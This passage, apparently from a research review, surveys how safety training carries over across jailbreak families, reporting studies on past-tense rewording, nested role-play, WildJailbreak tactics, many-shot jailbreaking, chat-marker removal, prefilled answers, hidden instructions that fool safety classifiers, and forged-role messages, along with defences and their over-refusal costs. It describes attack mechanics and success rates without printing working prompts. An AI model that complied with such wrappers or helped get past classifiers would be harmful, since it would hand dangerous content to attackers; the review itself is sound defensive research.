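Newer models were not always safer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried machine-optimised suffixes that other researchers had developed on an older model, Vicuna. By the stricter grader, the suffixes had an ASR of 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o, while past-tense rewording had 47% and 65%. One would expect these results if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o against known attacks and that training did not protect it against a new one, though the two models differ in many other ways.

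Explanations for why tense matters are still guesses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests in safety data may more often concern future or hypothetical events, or that models treat history as harmless. They also note that refusals learned in English often carry over to other languages, and propose that a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly but has to represent different tenses differently. They did not test this by examining a model's internal representations. OpenAI's input filters for o1 were also weaker against the past tense, blocking 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones.

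### Repetitions on newer models

These models are all old now, but the past-tense attack still works on newer ones. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, measured an average ASR of 58.8% for past-tense rewording on the same 100 requests across 11 models, including GPT-5 and o3. Their grader counted as a success any answer with information that someone could plausibly misuse, so some of the successful answers may only describe ordinary history.

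Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful matched experiment in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They put 370 harmful requests into five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent the same prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate of harmful answers changed little. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a new form and the original were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer harmful answers. Yet between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and a harmful one in some other form.

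Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest hidden gap. It gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original form and to no more than that in any other single form, but 27.8% of requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the five forms.

Testing each request in five forms also gives a model five chances to fail, so Zhou and colleagues checked the effect of repetition alone. They sent each original prompt five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, with sampling randomness set to its minimum. Neither model switched from a safe to a harmful response on any of the 370 requests. The asymmetry figures for Claude 3 Opus lack this baseline, and Zhou and colleagues did not run it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also checked whether the new forms kept the original meaning. The indirect questions did so only 82% of the time, but excluding the altered requests lowered Gemini's figure only from 27.8% to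 25.9%.

The models also responded inconsistently to harmless requests. Of 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous at first sight, the models refused between 6% and 18% in at least one other format despite not refusing them in the original. Training only on the harmful failures would correct the models' compliance with reformatted harmful requests, but could make them refuse more harmless ones.

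Models' answers seem especially sensitive to wording when a request has both good and bad uses. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five wordings of each of 115 such requests. On average, models answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the requests, all five unsafely for 21%, and gave a mixture for 25%. Most models ran with default sampling settings, so chance may account for some of the mixed results.

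Newer evidence on multi-turn attacks also shows that averages can mislead. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. Attacks with forged structured data, such as fake receipts, succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts and one of 2,184 single-turn attempts. Attacks in all other categories combined succeeded in 18 of 32,730 multi-turn attempts and nine of 34,453 single-turn attempts. A developer who saw only the totals might train against long conversations in general, when almost all the extra risk came from one technique.

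### Training on past-tense refusals

In their fine-tuning test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used about eight past-tense versions of each of 50 requests, all paired with the same one-sentence refusal. The number of refusals stayed at 394 throughout, and only the amount of ordinary conversation in the training data varied:

| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
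|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

394 examples were enough to stop the attack on new requests almost completely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not try fewer, so the minimum is unknown. Over-refusal depended heavily on the share of refusals in the mix. With 30% refusals, the model refused most of the borderline harmless requests and was no safer than with 5%. The 2% mix was a better compromise, with an ASR slightly below Llama 3 8B's 27% and an over-refusal rate far below that model's 19%.

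The experiment did not include a comparison model trained to refuse the same 50 requests in their direct form, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the past tense and how much from additional refusals of any kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo already refused all the direct requests, so training on those refusals might have taught it little, but it could still have made the model more cautious.

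Some evidence suggests that training on plain requests can help. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports safety-training s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on only plainly stated harmful prompts. Past-tense attacks still often worked afterwards, but substantially less often than before. That model had much weaker refusals to begin with, so plain examples had more room to improve them. The same training gave less protection against WildJailbreak, a broader collection of attacks, and *Self-Jailbreaking* concludes that safety data should also include adversarial prompts.

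The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment tested unseen requests in a format the model had trained on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no results for the fine-tuned models on future-tense questions, which had an attack success rate of 25% on the original model, or on other formats such as role-play.

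## Training on families of attack templates

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a few hundred examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense, but a public model faces thousands of other formats. Its developers can collect known formats in bulk and train on them all, or wait for a new attack to appear and train on variants of it. Both approaches rely on training against some attacks to protect the model against others.

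### What the frames in a nested role-play do

The outer frame of a nested role-play asks for a story, a harmless writing task that gives the model an ordinary instruction to follow. The inner frame moves the harmful request from the user to a character, who asks another character for the procedure. The procedure then belongs in the dialogue, and the story would be incomplete without it. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the outer frame sets up competing objectives, and the inner frame gives the request a form that safety data may not cover.

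DeepInception builds a virtual scene with several such layers, as *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) describes. Attackers can also use a routine task instead of a story. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) describes ReNeLLM, a program that rewords a request and places it inside a task such as completing code or filling in a table. Researchers call this scenario nesting.

The parts of a role-play wrapper depend on each other. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided four wrappers into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tried every combination on four open models. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the closing instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing instructions to one that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7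 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. These wrappers had only one layer, so the experiment does not show what a second story adds. But the results suggest that if every story in the training data ends with the same instructions, a model could learn to refuse the instructions and ignore the story.

A model could also learn to refuse all nested stories. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests in nested stories and to answer ordinary harmless questions. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse nested stories" both fit these examples, and the second is easier to learn. Only examples of helpful answers to harmless nested stories would contradict the second rule.

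Models do seem to learn shortcuts of this kind during safety training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, tracked a model through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good responses. For about the first 40 steps, refusals depended heavily on the markers that a chat program puts around every message. Between steps 40 and 100 that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model reacting to sensitive words. By then the model was earning almost the maximum reward, so it had little to gain from learning to recognise intent.

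Their remedy first masks each word of a harmful request in turn and measures how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests that contain the most influential words. Combined with hiding the chat markers during training, this cut over-refusal by more than 58%. An attack format such as a story could become a shortcut in the same way as chat markers, though the markers are not an attack format themselves.

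### Collecting tactics from real conversations

Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, built a public training set that includes harmless wrapped prompts. They took their attacks from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large logs of conversations between ordinary users and chatbots, in four steps:

1. They selected single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept the prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. About 16,850 remained.
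2. They read around 200 of these and defined 35 tactics.
3. GPT-4 went through all the prompts, extracted the plain request from each, and labelled the tactics, defining new ones where necessary.
4. A clustering program grouped tactics with similar definitions, which reduced 105,438 labels to 5,688 distinct tactics.

A tactic is smaller than a format. Examples include putting a content warning before the harmful material, blaming the model in advance for not complying, and disguising harm as humour. Many of the 5,688 tactics probably rely on the same devices as others, so there are far fewer attack families. Users combined about six tactics in the average prompt, whereas prompts in three public safety datasets that Jiang and colleagues examined averaged about two. The 5,688 tactics can form about 16 million pairs, which no training set could cover.

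Their program, WildTeaming, therefore picks a random combination of tactics and has a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. One filter removes rewrites that have drifted off topic, and another removes those that are no longer harmful. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming found a successful attack for 79.9% of 159 requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%. It was better at finding several different attacks for the same request, which makes it useful for producing training data. Averaging the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks within 30 tries gives 60.1 for WildTeaming and 44.9 for PAIR.

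The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts of four types:

| Type | Prompts | Response in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, harmful | 50,050 | A detailed refusal |
| Clean, harmless | 50,050 | A helpful answer |
| Wrapped, harmful | 82,728 | The refusal written for the clean version |
| Wrapped, harmless | 78,706 | A helpful answer |

The clean harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in wording or subject, and the wrapped harmless prompts look like jailbreaks. One sets up imaginary rules and code words to ask why left-handed people might face disadvantages in some fields. The wrapped harmful prompts are paired with the same refusals as their clean versions, so training on them already resembles consistency training.

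### What each type of data adds

Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples without refusals, plus 50,000 examples of each WildJailbreak type. They also trained versions without some of the types. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on clean requests from the public test set HarmBench, on new WildJailbreak attacks, and on DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which are human-written jailbreak templates. The last two columns show how often each version refused harmless prompts.

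| Safety data | Clean requests, ASR | WildJailbreak attacks, ASR | DAN, ASR | Clean harmless, refused | Wrapped harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Clean only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Clean harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Wrapped only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
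| Wrapped harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Both harmful types | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |

Training on clean data almost eliminated harmful answers to clean requests, but the model still answered more than half of the wrapped ones. At this scale, a shortage of plainly stated harmful requests is very unlikely to explain that failure. Training on wrapped data transferred better to clean requests, cutting the attack success rate on them from 59.1% to 20.8%.

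The model trained only on wrapped harmful prompts learned something close to "refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak". It refused 54.8% of harmless wrapped prompts but only 7.2% of harmless clean ones. A developer who tested for over-refusal with only clean prompts would have missed the problem.

Adding harmless examples to the training data also made the model safer against DAN. When Jiang and colleagues added harmless wrapped prompts with helpful answers to the harmful ones, DAN's ASR fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. Without the harmless prompts, the model may have learned to recognise the style of WildJailbreak, which language models wrote. Seeing harmful and harmless requests in the same style may have made it rely on the request itself. The larger training set may also have helped.

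The test on WildJailbreak attacks is fairly easy, because the same program produced the test and training prompts from the same tactics. DAN is a harder test, but prompts like it probably appeared in the chat logs that supplied the tactics, so it is closer to an unseen variant than an unseen family. Jiang and colleagues do not report results for nested role-play separately. The safety data did little damage to general ability. The model's score fell from 75.9 to 74.6 on one test of ordinary instructions and rose from 5.84 to 6.29 on a test of longer conversations.

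### Generating variants of an attack after it appears

Developers cannot collect attack formats that nobody has invented yet. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some attacks will succeed, that the developer will notice soon afterwards, and that the urgent task is to block all similar attacks. They did not change the main model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B) but adapted the defences around it, mainly an input classifier, Llama Guard 2.

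They tested six attack strategies. Each had a known version, from which the defences could learn, and an altered version that appeared only in testing:

| Strategy | Known version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the request | Adds translation, misspellings and random characters |
| Scenario nesting (ReNeLLM) | The request sits in a table or script to complete | The request sits in a paragraph to complete |
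| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | Shows many examples of compliance | Shows more examples |
| Crescendo | Escalates gradually over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or character codes | Uses Morse code |

For each strategy, Peng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a successful attack. The model summarised how the attack worked and then wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests, 1,000 attempts in all. Some attempts failed, including one that had lost most of its harmful aim once decoded.

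Five defences used these variants. The first used a language model to write text-matching patterns for the attacks. The second fine-tuned the input classifier on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. The third trained a simple statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The fourth gave the input classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt. The fifth added a short reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's message.

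Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on known versions and more than 15-fold on altered ones. Text-matching patterns also reduced the rate more than 15-fold on known versions, but their performance dropped much more on altered ones, as expected of a method that relies on exact wording.

Peng and colleagues chart the results for scenario nesting alone but don't give the numbers. The averages still provide an upper limit. If all six strategies count equally and every remaining success came from scenario nesting, its ASR would be at most 6/240, or 2.5%, of the original average for tables and scripts, and at most 6/15, or 40%, for paragraphs. The defence therefore stopped nearly all attacks in the layouts used in training, but a sizeable share could have succeeded after the change to paragraphs.

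Peng and colleagues call the altered versions "out-of-distribution", but each uses the same technique as its known version. Only the variants and the requests are unseen. For example, Morse code and a Caesar cipher are both ciphers. The results do not show whether a classifier trained on ciphers would also recognise a nested story.

An input classifier also has an easier task than the main model because it only has to decide whether to block a prompt. Training it cannot make the main model worse at writing stories, but the classifier can still block requests for harmless stories. Peng and colleagues tested for this with ordinary user messages from WildChat, which was also the source of their harmless training prompts, and found only a small increase in refusals. However, few of those messages would have resembled the attacks, and Jiang and colleagues found severe over-refusal on harmless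 prompts that resembled attacks.

Peng and colleagues also varied how many different attacks the classifier saw while keeping the size of its training set fixed. When they generated no variants, they filled the set by repeating the observed examples, and the average attack success rate over known and altered versions was 12%. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. The improvement clearly came from variety, although copies of a single example are the least varied comparison possible.

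### Trying to block a single topic

If there are too many formats to cover, narrowing the range of harmful requests might make the problem manageable. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop models from helping users build bombs. Human graders counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave accurate technical detail that went beyond a basic encyclopedia description and that a non-expert could act on.

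Researchers fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 HarmBench attacks covering many kinds of harm. Attacks made up 11%, 15% or 16% of each version's training data. The researchers then tested the models against four attacks: a collection of 321 published jailbreaks, PAIR, a request to discuss a weapon as a public policy problem, and a suffix found by random search.

| Model | Published jailbreaks | PAIR | Policy discussion | Random-search suffix |
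|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.36% | 0.38% | 100% | 100% |
| 11% attacks | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| 15% attacks | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 16% attacks | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fine-tuned models resisted the published jailbreaks and PAIR, both of which resemble the training attacks. They failed on the policy discussion attack, which has no elaborate wrapper. Although the defence covered only one topic, there were still many ways to ask about it. Each figure for the policy discussion attack comes from only ten answers, so the apparent rise with more training data may be chance. The commercial models of the time also failed on this attack, Claude 3 Opus in 40% of answers and GPT-4o in all of them.

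Wang, Hughes and colleagues also tested five existing classifiers and built a transcript classifier, which reads the user's message and the model's answer together. A program first converts the conversation to capital letters and encloses it in tags with random identifiers, so that text from the user cannot easily pass for an instruction to the classifier. GPT-4o then works through a checklist, and the program blocks the answer if any item raises a concern or if GPT-4o's reply has an unexpected structure. Instead of training this classifier, the researchers wrote its prompt by hand and improved it as they found attacks.

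They scored each classifier by making it strict enough to stop every successful attack and measuring what share of harmless requests it would then block. They considered it broken if that share was above 5%. All five existing classifiers broke when the attacker hid instructions to the classifier in the model's answer. One that used GPT-4o had to block no more than 0.24% of harmless requests to stop PAIR and the policy discussion, but would have had to block all of them to stop the hidden instructions.

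The transcript classifier scored 0.12% on PAIR, the policy discussion, the hidden instructions and the random-search suffixes. It missed one of the 321 published jailbreaks. Because it has no adjustable threshold, it could stop that one only by blocking everything, so its official score on the collection was 100%. In an open contest, six of more than 3,000 attempts succeeded. It was the most robust defence in the study, though it had the advantage of having been revised in response to attacks.

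Seeing the answer probably helps a transcript classifier because dangerous instructions have to contain much the same technical details whatever story surrounds them. But needing the answer first delays its decision, whereas an input classifier can decide before the model starts writing.

### Leaving families out of training

The cleanest way to test whether training carries over would be to train a model on every family except one and then attack it with the missing one. Some experiments set a harder test by training on only one family and attacking with others. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful requests rewritten in the past tense, with ReNeLLM, or with a mixture of six tactics (those two plus ciphers, code, less common languages and personas). The table also includes a separate model they trained on 3,000 requests from AART, a set of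 mostly clean prompts.

| Training data | Past-tense attacks, ASR | Persona attacks, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 44% |
| Past tense | 12% | 49% |
| ReNeLLM | 20% | 36% |
| Six tactics | 3% | 9% |
| AART | 11% | 15% |

Training on past-tense attacks gave no protection against persona attacks, which that model had not seen in training. Training on ReNeLLM attacks helped considerably against past-tense attacks but only slightly against persona attacks, even though ReNeLLM and persona attacks both place a request in an invented setting. Training on the mixture worked best against past-tense and persona attacks, but the mixture included both, so this result does not show that variety protects against new families. Wu and colleagues also included a rewritten prompt in the mixture only if it had already succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, which may have made those examples more useful.

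The AART model's training data contained few role-plays, yet it surprisingly resisted personas much better than either model trained on a single format. It also resisted past-tense requests as well as the model trained on them. Wu and colleagues did not design this comparison, and the underlying requests differed, so the quality of the requests may explain part of the difference. Training on another set of 3,000 requests, HH-RLHF, left the ASR on personas at 46%. Still, a narrow set of wrapped examples can evidently be worse than a good set of clean ones. The result also makes it more likely that extra refusals of any kind contributed to the improvement in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, though GPT-3.5 Turbo already had stronger refusals.

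*AttentionSwitch* reports a similar result for a defence that adjusts attention heads. The defence rejected 98.32% of attacks on average when trained only on hand-written templates, and 97.18% when trained only on machine-optimised strings. Both figures are slightly above the 96.58% it reached when trained on all three kinds of harmful prompt together, with over-refusal about one percentage point higher. The averages include attacks from the family used in training, so they are higher than they would be on unseen families alone. Rescaling a few components may also be enough to strengthen refusals that a model has already learned, in which case the choice of training examples would matter less than it does when a model has to learn to refuse.

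The results of Jiang and colleagues and of *Self-Jailbreaking* suggest that training on clean data works least well against WildJailbreak. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small reasoning models on 2,500 clean harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, the share of answers that a grader considered unsafe or controversial stayed at 83% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and fell from 82% to 74% for Qwen3-4B. A likely reason is that WildJailbreak combines two to seven tactics in each prompt, while Wu and colleagues' persona and past-tense tests each used one.

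### Why variety might matter more than amount

Wang, Xu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of when training carries over to an unseen wrapper. They represent a prompt inside the model as Wz + Vn, where z stands for its meaning and n for its surface features. A wrapper that preserves the meaning changes only n. The training data vary n in certain directions, and learning to answer correctly despite that variation makes the model less sensitive to those directions. For a new wrapper, the average change in the internal representation is at most

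ρ × [ (cos α / κ) × √(E / μ) + L × sin α ].

Here ρ is how far the wrapper moves the surface features, and α is the angle between that movement and the directions that training covered. E is the training error, κ measures variation along the covered direction that varies least, μ measures variation in meaning, and L is the model's sensitivity to directions that training did not cover.

If a wrapper lies entirely within the covered directions, α is zero and only the first term remains. More examples from the same families can then improve the guarantee by reducing E. If a wrapper lies entirely outside those directions, α is 90 degrees and the limit is ρL, which more examples from the same families may not change at all. A new family can help by adding a direction. The mathematical model is linear and assumes that wrappers never change the meaning, and Wang, Xu and colleagues did not measure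 these quantities in their experiments.

They also tested whether useful variety could come from prompts that are not attacks, by training the same models on 72,000 trick questions derived from a Chinese internet forum. One example is whether staying up late lengthens life, since it adds waking hours. On WildJailbreak, the share of unsafe or controversial answers fell from 83% to 72% for the DeepSeek model and from 82% to 64% for Qwen3-4B, larger drops than clean safety data had produced. On another collection of attacks, Strata-Sword, the trick questions did not help Qwen3-4B, whose rate went from 38.4% to 39.6%, while clean safety data lowered it to 30.0%.

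The trick questions outnumbered the safety examples by more than 14 to one, and the two sets used different training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the questions. The trick questions also included 681 with a safety theme, and Wang, Xu and colleagues did not try training without them. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 4.8% to 4.4% for the DeepSeek model and from 4% to 2% for Qwen3-4B, but those prompts were plain requests with no story framing, so they would not have revealed a tendency to refuse stories.

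## Training against fake transcripts

A fake transcript gives the model a false history to continue, whereas a story or a rewording changes how a request looks. Developers could train a model to refuse prompts that look like transcripts, but a model that learned to refuse one layout might fail as soon as an attacker changed it. They could instead try to teach the model not to treat text in a user's message as its own earlier replies. A model that learned this should resist transcripts in any layout.

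### How a model loses track of who wrote what

A chat model reads the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. The software around the model places special tokens between messages and labels each message "user", "assistant" or "tool" (for results from programs such as a web browser). If a user types the text of a special token, the software converts it into ordinary tokens, so a genuine special token never comes from a user. A model could therefore identify the author of any text by finding the last genuine special token before it and reading the label after that token.

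Models do not reliably follow that rule. In ordinary training conversations, users sound like users and assistants sound like assistants, so style alone usually reveals the author. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it on identical web text under different labels, so it could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran it on a conversation that included reasoning by the open model gpt-oss-20b. The probe gave the reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with correct labels, 83% without labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as a user's message. In a larger test on four models, users' text still got a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's when it was labelled as tool output.

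Style affected the models' behaviour too. When a user's message imitated the model's reasoning, 61% of attacks succeeded. Rewording the imitation to remove its style but keep its argument cut the success rate to 10%.

Fake transcripts come in three forms. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges, then adds the real request. In the second form, the attacker imitates, alters or leaves out the chat markers so the model misreads where a message ends or who wrote it. In a prefilled answer, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. *J-Anchor* (2026) defines this as fixing the first k tokens of the answer, which may be a brief agreement or several sentences, and letting the model generate the rest.

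Some developer interfaces let users prefill the start of the assistant's answer, so the prefilled text really is in the assistant's position. A model that never mistook a user's message for its own would still be vulnerable. To resist prefilling, it would have to abandon an answer that had started badly, as Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to do.

### Why more examples make the attack stronger

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that five invented exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0 but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers to requests about weapons, disinformation and similar harms was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The examples did not have to match the topic of the request if they were varied enough. For requests involving deception, a mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples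 of deception, while examples of discrimination alone failed.

If p is the probability of a particular harmful answer after n examples, the average of −log p followed a power law:

average of −log p = C × n^(−α) + K.

A lower value means a more successful attack. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly more examples help the attacker, and K is the floor, however many examples are added. Anil and colleagues found similar curves on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Many-shot jailbreaking therefore seems to use in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Users rely on that ability, so developers cannot simply remove it.

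Ordinary safety training, whether by imitating good answers or by reinforcement learning, raised C but did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues then trained models on good responses to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. This also raised C and left α almost unchanged.

Suppose α = 0.5, K = 0 and C = 16. With 64 examples, the average is 16/√64 = 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. If safety training doubles C to 32, the same prompt gives an average of 4 and a probability of about 2%. The attacker can get back to 14% with 256 examples, because 32/√256 = 2. In general,

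2C × m^(−0.5) = C × n^(−0.5) gives m = 4n,

so doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples. The attack is delayed, and it still works if the model accepts long enough prompts. An attacker who adds a second jailbreak that halves C needs only 64 examples again. Anil and colleagues found that adding a competing-objectives attack did increase harmful answers at every prompt length they tried.

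Reducing α would help much more. With C still at 16, halving α to 0.25 would raise the number of examples needed from 64 to 4,096. Raising K to 5 would keep the typical probability below 0.7% however many examples the attacker used. Neither α nor K changed much in any of the training runs. Larger models also had a larger α, presumably because they learn faster from examples.

Anil and colleagues changed the transcript's layout by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes affected C but not α, and if anything made the attack more effective. Over a long prompt, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real ones. Training a model to refuse the standard layout would probably do little to stop an attacker who can relabel the speakers.

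The attack still works on some newer models, though less often on the stronger ones. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured attack success rates of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 63.5%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this was with 32 or 64 examples. Two existing methods of safety training on multi-turn conversations cut Llama's rate to 28.0% and 25.0%. The more effective method also raised refusals on a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from 9% to 28%.

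Chen and colleagues got a larger reduction without any training by adding one invented exchange in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Placing the exchange after the attacker's request cut Llama's ASR to 4.2%, and the model refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts. Placing it at the start of the prompt left the ASR at 58.0%. This defence is also a small fake transcript, so it may depend on the same weakness as the attack. A model that had learned to disregard invented exchanges might disregard this one too.

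### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result from training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks, normal conversations and number sequences to continue. Some attacks showed an assistant answering harmful questions, and others showed it insulting users who had asked harmless ones. Each training example ended with an appropriate response, which refused the harmful question or politely answered the harmless one. Half of the attacks used real role markers, and the rest used randomly chosen imitations.

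They included imitation markers because a company that hosts a model can delete genuine ones from users' messages, which forces attackers to invent substitutes. The table shows the share of inappropriate responses to the longest attacks, averaged over two AI graders. These attacks contained 48 examples, except in the third set, where they contained 28.

| Test set | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuning | Both |
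|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Removing the markers was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that removing them worked partly because a small model has trouble following unfamiliar markers, in which case larger models would benefit less. Anil and colleagues found that substitute labels did not weaken the attack, which is consistent with this explanation.

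The effect on the curve also differed between insults and harmful questions. A negative slope means that more examples make the bad response more likely. For insults, the slope was −0.013 both with and without the genuine markers. Fine-tuning changed it to 0.001, and fine-tuning with the markers removed changed it to 0.005, so additional examples no longer helped the attacker. For the harmful questions from the training source, the slope was −0.022 with the markers removed, −0.011 with fine-tuning and −0.013 with both. Additional examples still helped the attacker there, but more slowly after fine-tuning.

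Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to their imitation markers, and report that models trained without the markers did not generalise beyond the training set. Prompt length may also explain part of the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful exchanges, or 65 insulting ones, and tested with up to 48, so they did not test attacks longer than those in training. They project that jailbreaks on the first set of harmful questions would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times as long as the prompts they used, but Chen and colleagues ran the same model with 256 examples. On those questions, fine-tuning may only have increased the number of examples the attack needs.

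The fine-tuned model was just as good as the original at learning to label digits as odd or even from examples, without instructions. It refused fewer harmless requests than the original. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, it got 7.73 and the original got 7.85, a difference well within chance. In long, ordinary conversations, graders found both models' replies about equally appropriate when they saw them one at a time. When they compared two replies to the same message, however, they preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on more varied harmless conversations would fix this.

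### Chat markers and prefilled answers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the other two forms in *ChatBug* and found that refusals depended partly on the presence of chat markers. Llama 3 gave no harmful answers to 520 plainly stated requests in its normal format, but gave harmful answers to 50% of them when the markers were missing. With another format's markers, the rate was 0.2%.

They tested adversarial training on Vicuna, an older open model that was especially vulnerable. They built examples of both forms, used 60% for training and kept 40% for testing. With Llama Guard 2 as the grader, the ASRs were:

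| Attack | Before training | 5 passes through the data | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers missing | 40.4% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Markers from another format | 37.9% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Same prefilled opening for every request | 89.4% | 23.1% | 1.9% |
| Prefilled opening written for the request | 88.5% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

Twenty passes over the training data stopped nearly all the attacks, but the test used only held-out examples of the same formats. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 6.15 after five passes and 6.02 after 20. Jiang, Xu and colleagues call this a significant loss of helpfulness, but they give no margin of error. When Ackerman and Panickssery compared two models on the same benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.33 to 0.57, so a fall of 0.26 could be chance. MT-Bench also contains few requests that an overcautious model would refuse, so it is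 a poor test of over-refusal.

Training against other jailbreaks gives uneven protection against prefilled answers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a defence designed for attacks in the prompt. Across five models and prefilled openings of five to 25 tokens, it reduced the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. But the rate for Llama 3 8B remained at 83.5% to 87.5%, which suggests that some models need training specifically on prefilled answers. More recent methods include prefilled answers in training. *INSEP* (2026) trains on 86 agreeable openings and tests on different ones, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies consistency training to prefilled answers.

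### Learning the layout or the author

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what such training teaches. It studies tool results that pose as messages from the user, which is similar to a jailbreak in which a user's text poses as the assistant's. In simulated office tasks, five of six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, followed a forged user message with both fake markers and a convincing style in more than 98% of attempts. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed it in 72.5% of attempts.

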